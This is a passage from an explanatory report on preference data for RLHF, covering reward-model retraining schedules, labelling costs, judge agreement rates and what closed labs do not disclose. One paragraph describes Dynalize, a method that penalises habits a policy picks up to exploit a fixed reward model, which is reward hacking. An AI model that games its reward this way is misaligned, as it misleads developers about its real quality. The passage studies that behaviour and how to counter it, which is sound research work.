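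Researchers have published more precise schedules than developers have. Shi and colleagues, whose method labels newer responses as better than older ones, update the reward model once for every two policy updates. The policy did worse when the reward model trained only on the new pairs or only on the earlier ones, which again favours keeping old data. They suggest that the earlier pairs keep the reward model from losing what it had learned.

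Developers can also leave the reward model fixed and compensate for its errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) describes a method called Dynalize, in which a separate language model periodically reads the policy's latest responses and their scores during training. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly and writes a penalty for each, which a judge then applies to new responses. The paper also tests retraining the reward model on those habits as an alternative. It presents adaptive correction during training as a gap in existing work, which suggests that many developers still train against a fixed reward model.

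### What a comparison costs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a human comparison costs $2 to $5 and a model's judgement about a tenth of that. These are round numbers from a textbook-style guide, not from a developer's accounts. The table applies these prices to 100,000 pairs and adds a rough estimate for generating the responses.

| Step | Cost for 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|
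| People label the pairs | $200,000 to $500,000 |
| A model labels the pairs | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| An 8-billion-parameter policy writes both responses | Under 5 hours on one GPU |

The generation estimate assumes 500 tokens per response, or 100 million tokens in total, and a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second. Each token takes about 16 billion operations. A reasoning model that generates 20,000 tokens per response would need about a week on the same GPU, which is still cheap compared with human labels.

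The guide advises having three people judge each pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one split is 67%, so only unanimous pairs are kept. If each person independently picks the better response 80% of the time, all three agree on 52% of pairs, and the cost per usable pair nearly doubles. The rule discards a larger share of on-policy pairs because more of them are near-ties.

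*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also reports that model judges agree with people 85% to 90% of the time. That is well above the roughly 70% that Guo and colleagues measured for PaLM 2 L, and above the rate at which OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another. Judges have improved since 2024, but discarding disputed pairs would also raise the figure, so it may not hold when a policy's responses are close in quality.

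The cost of human writing is the hardest to estimate. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to compare their method with supervised training on an equal amount of high-quality human writing, but they could not afford to collect it after spending thousands of labeller hours on comparisons. They give no price per summary. The gap in cost between writing a response and judging one is presumably wider for long or specialised answers.

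Regenerating responses doesn't in itself require more labels. Five batches of 20,000 comparisons cost as much to label as one batch of 100,000. But developers have to wait for each batch and use more compute to retrain. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter policy, so restarting it in each of five rounds would have taken about 1,600. Moving new parameters to the machines that generate text is quick by comparison, and Moonshot does it in under 30 seconds for K2.

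Fresh responses may also reduce the number of labels a developer needs. *LIONs* (2024) trained one model with offline DPO on 10,000 pairs and another on 100,000. The first scored 12.7 on Arena-Hard and the second 14.9. One round of DPO on 10,000 pairs of the first model's own responses made it about as good as the second, using 20,000 pairs in total. A reward model labelled the new pairs, and the paper warns that a different one might change the result. If people had supplied the labels at $2 to $5 each, needing 80,000 fewer would have saved $160,000 to $400,000, assuming that human labels worked equally well.

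### What closed laboratories don't disclose

Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of 20 November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. Meta published Llama 3's parameters but not its preference pairs. Llama 2 and the early version of Claude have long papers about their human feedback, but *RLHF Workflow* says that the missing data, models and training details make the results harder to reproduce.

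For a closed model, outsiders usually can't find out where the responses came from, what share of the labels came from people, how often the developer refitted the reward model or how many old comparisons it kept. The papers on InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant report many of these details, but both date from 2022, before model judges were widely used. Companies have since been able to compare fresh human labels with model labels on responses from large policies. If they ran such comparisons, the results would be more informative than most of the public evidence, but a developer that found no benefit would have had little reason to publish that result.
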